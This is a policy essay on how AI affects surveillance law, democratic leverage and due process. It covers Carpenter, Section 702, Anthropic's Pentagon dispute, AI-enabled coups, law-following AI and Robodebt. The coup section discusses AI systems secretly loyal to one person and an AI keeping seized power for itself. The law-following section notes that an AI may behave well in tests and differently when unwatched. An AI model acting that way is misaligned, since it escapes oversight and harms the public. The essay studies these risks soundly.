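In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine. The FBI suspected Timothy Carpenter of a string of armed robberies and obtained 127 days of location records from his phone company, nearly 13,000 points, under a law that required less than probable cause. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining seven days or more of such records is a search and generally requires a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that users do not really choose to share their location, because people cannot take part in modern life without a phone and phones log location automatically. He also noted that the tracking was cheap.

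Roberts called the decision narrow. It did not cover ordinary security cameras or the collection of data for national security, and it left *Miller* and *Smith* in place. (Carpenter himself stayed in prison, because the agents had relied in good faith on the law as it then stood.)

The decision also did not address whether the government may buy data that it would need a warrant to demand. Many phone apps send users' locations to data brokers, which gather and resell personal information. A 1986 law stops phone and email companies from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government, but it does not cover most brokers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026), agencies often argue that *Carpenter* applies only when the government compels a company to hand over data, and as of April no court had ruled on that argument. FBI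 director Kash Patel confirmed in March 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' data.

Suppose the government wants to know where a woman went last month:

| How it finds out | Does it need a warrant? |
|---|---|
| Officers follow her in public | Generally no |
| It compels her phone company to hand over its records | Yes, since *Carpenter* |
| It buys records of her phone's location from a broker | Agencies say no |
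| An app company volunteers the records | Probably not |

The government learns much the same about her in each case, but only the first method is expensive. Agencies reasonably argue that it seems odd to forbid only the police from buying records that advertisers and private investigators can buy, but the police, unlike advertisers, can arrest her. Roberts's reasoning also applies to the purchase, since sharing her location with the broker was even less of a choice than sharing it with her phone company.

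### European law

Europe has no general equivalent of the third-party doctrine. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data whoever holds it, so a government that obtains data from a company must justify it, usually under the proportionality test. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that governments may not make phone companies keep everyone's traffic and location data as a routine measure against crime, but may do so for a limited time when they face a serious threat to national security.

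The European Court of Human Rights is more permissive about intelligence agencies. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it held that a state may intercept communications in bulk if there are strong safeguards at every stage, and found Britain in breach partly because no independent body had authorised the interception. The woman in the example would still be better off in Europe, because courts there can consider whether the state needed her data even if it bought the data.

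### What it would cost to read everyone's messages

Bankston and Soltani priced the tracking of one person. The cost of reading a whole population's messages depends on the following assumptions:

- The population is 340 million, about that of the United States, and each person sends 100 messages a day averaging 15 words. That is about 2,000 tokens per person (a token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word).
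- For each person, the model also reads 200 tokens of instructions and writes a 50-token note, for instance on the person's political views.
- The government already has the messages in readable form and pays a published list price. OpenAI launched its small model GPT-5 nano in August 2025 at $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written.

The model would read 748 billion tokens a day for $37,400 and write 17 billion for $6,800. The total is $44,200 a day, or about $16 million a year, which is less than five cents per person. The same amount would pay for the five-car team to follow fewer than seven people for a year.

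Human readers could not do this. At 250 words a minute, they would need six minutes for each person monitored, so the state would have to employ more than four million people to read eight hours every day.

Using a better model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, would raise the bill to about $304 million a year at its October 2025 launch price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. That is still less than half of one per cent of what the United States spends on national intelligence. Both prices are more than a year old, and the price of a given level of model ability has tended to fall.

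The estimate leaves out collection and storage, which could easily cost more than the reading. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, would also keep many messages out of reach. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, a government that cared about mistakes would have 340,000 innocent people to check daily. At ten minutes each, that would take about 7,000 full-time staff. A government that only wanted a list of likely critics could skip the checking.

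Reading everyone's messages in this way would almost certainly violate the Fourth Amendment. But the law now has to limit surveillance that high costs used to limit, and records bought from a broker cost just as little to read.

### Searching Americans' messages under Section 702

The US government already holds a large store of private messages that it can search without a warrant. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, lets intelligence agencies require US companies to hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad. A special court approves the programme's rules once a year but does not approve each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

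When a target writes to someone in Chicago, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI can then search the collected messages for the name or email address of the person in Chicago. Privacy groups want the FBI to get a warrant first.

Courts disagree about whether the Constitution already requires a warrant to search lawfully collected messages. The special court has repeatedly held that doing so is not a separate search under the Fourth Amendment. In February 2025 a federal district court in New York became the first to hold that these searches require a warrant unless an exception applies. The case was still on appeal when the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* described it. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

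In *Section 702*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, CSIS security expert Emily Harding argues against requiring a warrant. She argues that the government does not need one to read what it lawfully owns, just as the FBI can get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority. She also thinks the requirement would be unworkable. If a known terrorist in Syria emails a person in California, one email is not probable cause, so the FBI could not look for more.

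Her example is weaker than it seems, because the FBI could still search for the Syrian's address and read everything the Syrian and the Californian had written to each other. It would miss the Californian's messages to other foreign targets, which is a real loss. The tax comparison is also imperfect, because people knowingly send their returns to the government, whereas the Californian thought the email was private.

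Harding also argues that the searches affect few Americans. The FBI ran 7,413 in 2025, and only about a quarter returned anything. But the low number also makes a warrant rule more practical, since agents would file about twenty applications a day, or five or six if they needed a warrant only to read what a search had found. The number also may not stay low. The FBI ran 119,383 such searches in 2022, and the number fell largely because of internal rules that Congress wrote into law in 2024. Those rules require a lawyer or supervisor to approve each search, and they would become much more important if software could search for thousands of names overnight.

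A warrant rule would protect only Americans and people in the United States. A student in Lagos who uses an American email service has no comparable protection, although the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone from arbitrary interference with privacy. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a data-sharing agreement with the United States, partly because of Section 702.

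Congress let Section 702 lapse, and it was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026. Collection continues because orders issued before the repeal stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center, a legal institute that favours a warrant rule, dates the court's latest approval to 17 March 2026, which gives the agencies until March 2027.

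Supporters hope to restore the programme before the new Congress meets by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has said a version passed next year would be "very different". As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the programme in the defence bill.

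### The bills in Congress

The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which Democrats and Republicans introduced in both chambers in March 2026, combines most of the reforms. Warren Davidson, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, sponsor it in the House. The bill would:

- require a warrant to read Americans' communications held under Section 702, with exceptions for emergencies, for consent and for people already under a court order;
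- ban federal agencies from buying Americans' information from brokers without a warrant;
- require a warrant for location data however the government gets it;
- require a warrant to compel companies to hand over browsing history, search records and conversations with AI chatbots.

The last two items respond most directly to AI. People tell chatbots things they would not put in an email, and under the third-party doctrine a government could argue that this gives up their privacy. Under the bill, companies could still volunteer data other than location to the government. The bill also regulates how the government gets records but does little to address what a model may infer from records the government holds lawfully.

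Critics object that the bill largely repeats a 2023 proposal that Congress did not accept (Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, University of Pennsylvania, 2026). That description is fair, but the earlier votes were close. In April 2024 the House rejected a warrant rule for Section 702 on a 212 to 212 tie. A few days later it voted 219 to 199 for a separate ban on buying data to avoid a warrant, but the Senate never voted on it.

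Writers at Lawfare, a national security law site, also object that data brokers have nothing to do with Section 702. The legal authorities are separate, and Congress could pass either reform alone, but a warrant rule for only one source would give agencies a reason to rely more on the other.

Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

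### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Until Congress acts, one of the few other limits on AI surveillance is what the companies that make the models will agree to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let the US military use them, but its contracts prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), on 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, on 26 February it refused, and on 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, which led the department to remove it from its systems.

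The Pentagon held that the limit was unnecessary and that the decision was not the company's to make. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in using AI for it, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials also feared that Anthropic might change or restrict the model during an operation.

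Anthropic replied that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not caught up with AI. He pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and that an AI model can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

The two sides disagreed more about what the law already forbids than about whether mass surveillance is acceptable. If Parnell meant intercepting everyone's messages, he was right that the law forbids it. It is much less clear that present law prohibits analysing purchased location data on every adult, if that also counts as mass surveillance, and a contract for "any lawful use" would probably allow it.

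Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, set aside one designation. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that any replacement supplier would also have to agree or risk the label.

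Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the label upheld in Washington remains in force.

The Pentagon has a good point about who should decide. A private company's contract is a poor way to limit government power, since voters did not choose the company, it can change its terms, and its terms do not bind its competitors. But this is a better argument for legislation than for letting the Pentagon decide. Neither court ruled on whether the surveillance Anthropic refused to support would be lawful.

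### Whether to change the Constitution

Amodei had raised the legal problem in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, before the dispute became public. He argued that the Fourth Amendment may not forbid all domestic mass surveillance, because the government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. In the past, nobody could have sorted through that many conversations, but AI could transcribe them and infer most citizens' loyalties. He said he would support new civil liberties laws, or perhaps even a constitutional amendment, to guard against such abuses.

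The essay included no draft of either. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked more specifically for the government to close the gap that lets agencies buy and analyse data in bulk. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would close much of that gap.

*How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) advises some scepticism of Amodei because he runs an AI company and has a financial stake. His financial interest in a surveillance ban is mixed. A ban would rule out possible government business for Anthropic, but it would also bind competitors to a limit that has already cost Anthropic contracts. His counterexample therefore has to be judged on its merits, and it mostly holds up. A judge might extend *Carpenter* to the recording of all public conversations, but the decision itself does not cover it, and people would have to live with the recordings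 until a court ruled.

An amendment would be very hard to pass and hard to write. "The government shall not conduct mass surveillance" would leave judges to decide whether a network of traffic cameras is mass surveillance. A ban on using AI to analyse personal data would stop the tax authority from using it to check returns for fraud, and would not cover a future technology that nobody calls AI.

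A more promising approach is to define what counts as a search. The text could provide that the government searches a person when it compiles records into an account of her movements, associations or beliefs, however it obtained the records. The Fourth Amendment's requirement that searches be reasonable would then apply. This definition would cover Amodei's recordings and the purchase of a month's location data, but not ordinary tax checks.

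The amendment would also cover a detective who spends an afternoon reading a suspect's public posts, which seems too strict. Judges could decide that a brief look at one suspect is reasonable without a warrant and that a file on every resident is not. That gives them a good deal of discretion, but they already have it under the word "unreasonable". The amendment would at least stop a government from avoiding the question of reasonableness by buying data from a broker.

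Congress could put the same definition into an ordinary statute much sooner and fix the wording if it worked badly, although a later Congress could also repeal it. A sensible order would be to pass the statute now and consider a constitutional amendment once courts have tested the definition.

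## Rights that rest on rulers needing the people

A rule against warrantless tracking protects people only while the government obeys it, and governments obey such rules partly because breaking them is costly. Citizens can strike, refuse to pay taxes, refuse to fight or revolt. These threats give them popular leverage, the power people hold over rulers because rulers need their work, taxes, military service or consent. An argument that AI could weaken political rights starts from this power:

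1. Rulers grant political rights, and go on respecting them, partly because they need soldiers, workers and taxpayers.
2. AI and autonomous weapons could replace much of what those people supply.
3. So political rights could lose much of their support, even if nobody changes a word of the constitution.

Elections could continue while the government had less and less to lose by ignoring the result. How likely this is depends on whether rulers also respect rights for reasons other than needing the people. If they do, those reasons might be enough for them to keep respecting rights.

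### Votes and the threat of revolt

In the nineteenth century, the wealthy men who controlled Western parliaments gave the vote to poorer men, who could then tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains this as a way to make promises of future redistribution believable.

Suppose poor people can revolt in about one year in ten. In such a year the elite can promise to share its wealth from then on, but everyone knows it will have no reason to do so in the other nine. Giving poor people the vote solves this problem because they will then set taxes even in years when they can't revolt. The elite accepts this because it would lose everything in a revolution.

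If poor people can threaten revolt nearly every year, the elite will have to pay them nearly every year, so its promise to keep paying becomes believable. The elite can then offer welfare and keep its power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state from its rulers in the nineteenth century but parliamentary democracy only in 1919.

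Earl Grey, the British prime minister, told Parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." He had a reason to exaggerate the danger of revolution, since he needed the votes of nervous landowners. Comparing calm and troubled years gives better evidence of whether the threat of unrest led to reform. Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote in the 1850s, when Britain was fairly quiet, and the House of Commons saw no need. In 1867, after an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, Parliament expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

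The model assumes that an elite cannot take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by arguing that people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. France is a counterexample. It introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions in 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power the next year. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (1999), the same economists allow for coups, which they expect more often in very unequal societies, where democracy costs the rich more. AI could therefore endanger democracy both by making a revolt hopeless and by making society more unequal.

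### Armies and votes

In *Forged Through Fire*, the political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth connect rights to the kind of army that rulers needed. NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy* summarises their account. Medieval rulers relied on heavy cavalry, which needed few peasants, so aristocrats kept their power. Gunpowder weapons required large infantries, and elites had to concede some rights to fill them. The US military began actively recruiting Black soldiers only midway through the Second World War, when it ran short of men, and Black voters became more important to politicians after the war. Similarly, the United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

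However, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both conscripted millions of men who had no real vote. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth claim only that governments desperate for soldiers "may be forced to pay more attention to the common man", as quoted in the Claremont Review of Books. Soldiers also need some way to organise, and a government willing to shoot deserters can often stop them from doing so.

Marginal Revolution's post *Forged Through Fire* (2017) quotes a question that follows from the book, whether the democratic bargain will hold once ordinary people matter less to defence. The United States has partly tested this. It ended the draft in 1973 and has since fought with volunteers and more and more machines, but the young men it no longer drafted kept the vote. This is only mildly reassuring, because the government still needed those men to work and pay taxes.

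### Oil states, and rights won without leverage

A government funded by oil needs taxpayers much less. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues treat such "rentier states" as a preview of government with AI. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, extends the comparison, arguing that governments and companies that earned their income from AI would have little reason to pay for schools or wages.

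The evidence on oil is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich states tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway had universal suffrage by 1913, more than fifty years before it found oil, and remained a democracy. Kuwait's rulers gave women the vote in 2005, although they relied mainly on oil revenue, but in 2024 the emir suspended the elected parliament for up to four years. A state that has little need of its citizens can evidently still give them rights, but it can also easily take them away.

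People with little leverage have also won rights. Acemoglu and Robinson mostly credit changed attitudes for women's suffrage. British suffragettes bombed a house belonging to the politician David Lloyd George, but the two do not think suffragettes posed a serious threat of revolution. Women's work during the First World War probably also helped them win the vote, so they are an imperfect example of a group with little leverage.

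People with severe disabilities can rarely threaten a government with a strike. In August 1941 Hitler halted the gassing of disabled patients in Germany after families and churchmen protested, although doctors continued to kill patients by other means. The protesters had leverage that the patients lacked, because the government needed their support during the war. But they also had to care about the patients, which leverage alone would not have made them do.

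These cases show that values matter, but they are weak evidence that rights would survive AI. When a group with no leverage has won protection, it has usually had allies whom the rulers needed. AI could reduce the leverage of nearly everyone at once, leaving no such allies.

### The cost of a strike

A simple model illustrates how people's leverage over a ruler could fall. Suppose that respecting a certain right costs the ruler 5% of the country's output each year, and that all workers contribute equally to output. The ruler respects the right only if a strike would cost more than that.

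About 60% of output in the United States has gone to pay for labour for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If people supply 60% of output, a strike by a fifth of them cuts output by 12%, and the ruler gives way. If machines do most of the work and people supply 10%, the same strike cuts output by 2%, and the ruler ignores it.

| Share of output people supply | Cost of a strike by a fifth of them | Share who must strike to cost the ruler 5% |
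|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | About 8% |
| 25% | 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 2% | 50% |
| 4% | 0.8% | Impossible, since a strike by everyone costs 4% |

Strikes by 8% of workers are hard to organise but fairly common. A strike by half of them is much harder to organise, particularly if the government can read their messages.

The model leaves out several things. Some of them would make leverage fall sooner:

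- **Replacement.** What matters is how well the ruler can manage without the strikers. If AI could quickly take over 80% of their work, the 12% strike would cost only 2.4%, even though people still supplied 60% of output before it began.
- **Force.** The ruler can also break the strike. If that costs 8% of output with human police, some of whom will refuse, it is cheaper to respect the right. If armed drones could do it for 1%, the ruler would use them.
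- **Time.** A three-month strike that costs 12% of output while it lasts costs only 3% of a year's output. The right costs 5% every year, so the strikers have to convince the ruler that they will strike again.

Even if rulers needed fewer workers, people could keep some leverage, because a few workers can hold up a great deal of other work. In January 2019, during a US government shutdown, about ten air traffic controllers stayed at home and flights into New York's LaGuardia airport briefly stopped. The shutdown ended the same day, although pressure on the president had been growing for weeks. Some rights also benefit rulers, as when a free press exposes officials who steal. And many rulers respect rights because they believe in them or because courts and rival politicians would resist violations.

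It is uncertain whether people's share of output will fall towards 10%, since it has stayed near 60% through the arrival of tractors and computers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to harder ones, but AI could do the harder ones too. Economists often answer that people will still find work in the tasks where AI's advantage over them is smallest. Anthropic's Dario Amodei doubts that this would protect wages if AI became thousands of times more productive than people. In 2026 AI does a great deal of programming and office work, but people still repair power lines and staff the police. The loss of leverage is therefore a forecast, and it depends on robots as well as software.

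### AI-enabled coups

Someone could use AI to seize power in a single step. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this in their report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson discusses on AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast. Traditional plotters need some soldiers to join them and most of the others to stand aside. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Machines could remove this obstacle in three ways:

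- **Open loyalty to one person.** A president or a company's chief executive replaces staff with AI systems that obey only him.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who helps to build an AI system hides an instruction in it to serve him. Armies and ministries then adopt the system without knowing.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group controls AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

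*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that leaders already in office could seize power in a "self-coup", and that a private group could do so by building an automated army from scratch.

Human soldiers are not a reliable safeguard. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square in 1989, the government had to look for other commanders, and it found them. Still, a ruler who expects refusals may not give the order at all. A ruler with an obedient machine army would not have to worry about refusals.

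An AI system might also turn against the plotters. A commenter in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to take over a country would have to trust it with weapons and could not easily use people to control it. A system with goals of its own could then keep the power for itself. This is a good reason for a careful politician not to try, but it is less likely to deter one who faces prison after losing an election.

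### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that no one has to plan. Governments and companies replace people one job at a time, each for a sensible reason, such as lower costs or fear of a rival. States come to rely on taxing AI profits instead of wages, and on automated police that do not question orders. Laws may become so complicated that citizens need AI to understand them. People might still vote, and might even be richer than before, but have little influence over what happens.

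They also argue that fixing one part of the problem can make another worse. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone with a monthly payment. People no longer go hungry, but the state can now pressure them by threatening to stop the payments.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that democracy depends in the end on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that the social contract might fail without that need. He also worries about extreme concentrations of wealth. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that no distribution of wealth would preserve the population's leverage. His point would hold even if every citizen owned shares in AI companies, because a government that no longer needed the shareholders could confiscate the shares. Spreading wealth widely could still slow the loss of leverage by helping people pay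 for lawyers, newspapers and campaigns.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, through feedback loops that all make the problem worse. He argues that people in real societies interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so the path could reverse or break into open conflict. Social upheaval might even start before the AI they expect arrives, because people respond to their expectations.

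Jedlička is right that people will resist, but their resistance may not work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help states predict and shut down protests. People could win a good deal by resisting while most output still depends on them, but far less afterwards. Jedlička's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that disempowerment is likely than against the warning that it would be hard to undo. Kulveit and colleagues think it is possible to intervene now, although they know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment.

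### Banning autonomous weapons at home

In his June 2026 essay on AI policy, Amodei proposes banning the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country, including by the police. He accepts that a democracy may need them against a foreign army, but sees no justification for using them against its own citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that a country that gives up the benefits of AI may lose out to countries that don't, and they expect such limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. A domestic ban avoids this problem, which most such limits face, because it leaves the country's defence against foreign armies largely intact, so competition with rivals gives the country little reason to abandon the ban.

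A ban on fully autonomous weapons is hard to word, because the term usually covers only weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval. If one officer approved targets for 500 armed drones, the ban would permit them, but the government would need one loyal officer instead of 500. If the purpose is to preserve people's power to refuse, the law should also limit how many armed machines one person may direct.

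In the United States, Congress could pass the ban and refuse money for the weapons, and courts could order officials to stop using them. But the president commands the armed forces, and a court order means little if he ignores it and controls the drones. Prosecutors have hardly ever used the criminal penalties in the existing law against using the army as police, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878. A ban on police forces owning such weapons would be easier to enforce, because inspectors and journalists could find a warehouse of drones before anyone launched them. The weapons the military keeps for foreign wars would remain a danger, since it could fly them home.

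### Making military AI obey courts and legislatures

Amodei wants the autonomous weapons that remain to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human officers rather than simply follow whatever orders they receive. A legal review panel or the courts might hold an "off switch", and developers might also, or instead, train the systems to seek out and obey legitimate authority.

The armed forces would operate the weapons, so a president planning a coup could order technicians to disconnect the off switch. A design that requires regular renewal would be safer. For example, the weapons could stop working inside the country unless a court and a legislative committee each supplied a new code every month. The president would then have to defeat the lock, not just block a signal. The US Constitution similarly bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time.

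With a lock of this kind, an enemy might steal or jam the codes, and a partisan judge might withhold them during a real invasion. Requiring the codes only for domestic operations would reduce both dangers, but the software would then have to identify reliably where it was and whom it was facing. Independent engineers would also have to inspect the software after every update, with a legal right of access that the military could not withdraw.

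### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to obey the law themselves. They define AI agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. An agent would refuse an illegal order even from its owner, much as a soldier should refuse to shoot prisoners. The law would give it duties without making it a legal person with rights. O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to verify that agents obey the law before entrusting them with state power.

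Suppose a president tells the government's AI agents to delete 200,000 eligible voters from the register a week before an election. Human clerks might refuse, leak the order or work slowly. Ordinary AI agents might finish the job in minutes, while law-following ones would refuse. The proposal therefore replaces one source of the public's leverage over rulers, officials' ability to refuse orders, with a rule in software.

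Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the legal side is workable, since Spain already recognises entities that have legal duties without being legal persons. But she doubts the technical side, because an AI system may appear to follow the law during tests and behave differently when nobody is checking. O'Keefe and colleagues call their own account only a first step.

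Disputed orders are another difficulty. If the president's lawyers write an opinion that the deletions are legal, an agent must decide whether to believe them before any judge has ruled. A sensible rule would be for the agent to refuse hard-to-reverse actions until a court decides, because delaying a lawful deletion by a week does much less harm than wrongly deleting voters before an election. The rule would be too slow for a police emergency, so the agent would have to follow more specific instructions there.

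Rulers can also change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament's approval. Storm troopers had filled the building, and police had already arrested many of the Communist deputies. A law-following system would have had to judge whether that vote was valid and, if it accepted the vote, would have enforced the laws that followed. Such systems protect well against a sudden illegal coup but poorly against a government that gradually legalises what it wants.

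Congress could enforce the design by forbidding agencies to use AI agents that outside testers had not approved. The rule should cover use, not only purchases, because agencies could otherwise avoid it by building their own systems or retraining systems after the test.

### Dividing control

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend spreading control of powerful AI. For instance, a government could buy military systems from several companies, require more than one person to approve sensitive uses, and give legislators and courts access to capable models of their own. Amodei similarly thinks that neither governments nor companies can safely hold the technology alone. (Limits on the companies themselves raise separate questions about rights against private parties.)

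This remedy largely avoids the problem of finding an enforcer, because each holder has a selfish reason to watch the others. James Madison defended the separation of powers in 1788 on the same principle, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." But sharing the most powerful models more widely makes theft easier, so it would be better to share access to a model than the files needed to run it.

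AI systems with different owners can still be alike. Amodei warns that AI companies use similar training methods and may build many products on a few base models, so the systems could all fail in the same way. If the army, the police and the courts all ran versions of one model, a single hidden instruction might compromise all three.

The division can also protect powerful people from one another without protecting anyone else. Acemoglu and Robinson note that between 1859 and 1865, Britain's Liberal prime minister, Lord Palmerston, and the Conservative leader, Lord Derby, colluded to keep votes for working men off Parliament's agenda. They were rivals, but neither wanted a larger electorate. An agreement between a president and three AI companies could work in much the same way. Bodies that answer to ordinary people, such as unions, local governments and elected auditors, would therefore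 also need some of the control.

### Timing

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests that people should use temporary leverage to win lasting gains. Poor people in the nineteenth century were better off with the vote than with a year of generous relief. If AI will reduce popular leverage, voters and workers are in a similar position now and should prefer protections that a later government would find hard to reverse.

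In 1850, the French government needed only a new law to take the vote from 2.8 million men. A ban on armed drones would be just as easy to repeal. A rule requiring human officers to do armed policing would be somewhat harder to undo. A government could repeal it in a day, but it would still have to build the machines and dismiss hundreds of thousands of armed officers, some of whom might refuse to go.

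## Automated government decisions and the right to a human

When a government replaces officials with software, it removes people who might refuse a bad order or listen to citizens. Most disputes with a state are ordinary ones, such as when someone thinks an office has stopped her benefit or demanded money from her by mistake.

Due process is the set of procedures that a government must follow before it takes something important away from a person. It has four main parts:

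- **Notice.** The office tells her what it plans to do, in time for her to respond.
- **Reasons.** It tells her which facts and which rule it relied on.
- **A hearing.** She can put her side to someone who has the power to change the decision.
- **An appeal.** A body outside the office can overturn the decision.

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments guarantee due process in the United States, and the right to a fair hearing in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights provides some of the same protections. People generally get more procedural protection when more is at stake. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a welfare office cut off someone's benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let the government stop disability payments before a full hearing and set out a test that American courts still use. Courts weigh how much the person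 stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how much of a burden it would put on the government.

### Robodebt

In 2016 Australia's welfare agency began issuing debt notices automatically, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office had only yearly totals. The software divided each person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported.

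Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she earns nothing, reports that, and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The software spreads her A$26,000 evenly over the year, so she seems to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she claimed. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the agency concludes that she was entitled to nothing and demands A$6,500 that she does not owe.

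Officers previously asked employers for payslips before raising a debt. They made about 20,000 such checks a year, and the software made roughly as many in a week.

| Part of due process | What happened under Robodebt |
|---|---|
| Notice | Some letters went to old addresses, so people first heard of the debt from a debt collector |
| Reasons | The letters did not explain that the agency had averaged a year's income |
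| Hearing | People had to disprove the debt with payslips that were often years old, and the first letters left out the helpline number |
| Appeal | From 2017 tribunal members set aside debts that rested only on averaging, but the agency kept using the method until late 2019 |

In 2021 federal judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. A royal commission later heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

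The lack of reasons probably did the most damage, because anyone who knew about the averaging could have seen the flaw. The appeals worked for the few people who brought them, but the agency did not apply the rulings to anyone else. A program repeats its mistake in every similar case, so when a tribunal finds a fault in an automated method, the government should have to recheck every decision made with that method.

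### Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- a law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

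Under the contract and consent exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, the person affected can at least demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The article does not spell out these minimum protections for decisions that a law authorises, the exception governments are most likely to use. A European Robodebt would have failed under Article 22 because no law authorised the income averaging, but a parliament could have passed one.

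Shany lists similar provisions elsewhere. China's 2021 personal information law lets people reject significant decisions that software makes alone, and the Council of Europe's updated data protection convention requires the decision-maker to consider the affected person's views.

Because of the word "solely", organisations could try to avoid Article 22 by having a human sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *SCHUFA* (December 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and the bank refused the loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no remedy, since the agency would have made no decision and the bank could not have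 explained the score.

The Austrian customer whom a phone company refused a contract relied on a related right, the right to an explanation. In that case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the court also said that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that the company could tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data. An explanation like "you would have passed with two more years at the same address" gives someone a fact to correct or an argument to make. The court tied the explanation to the right to contest the decision, which is hard to use without knowing what to contest.

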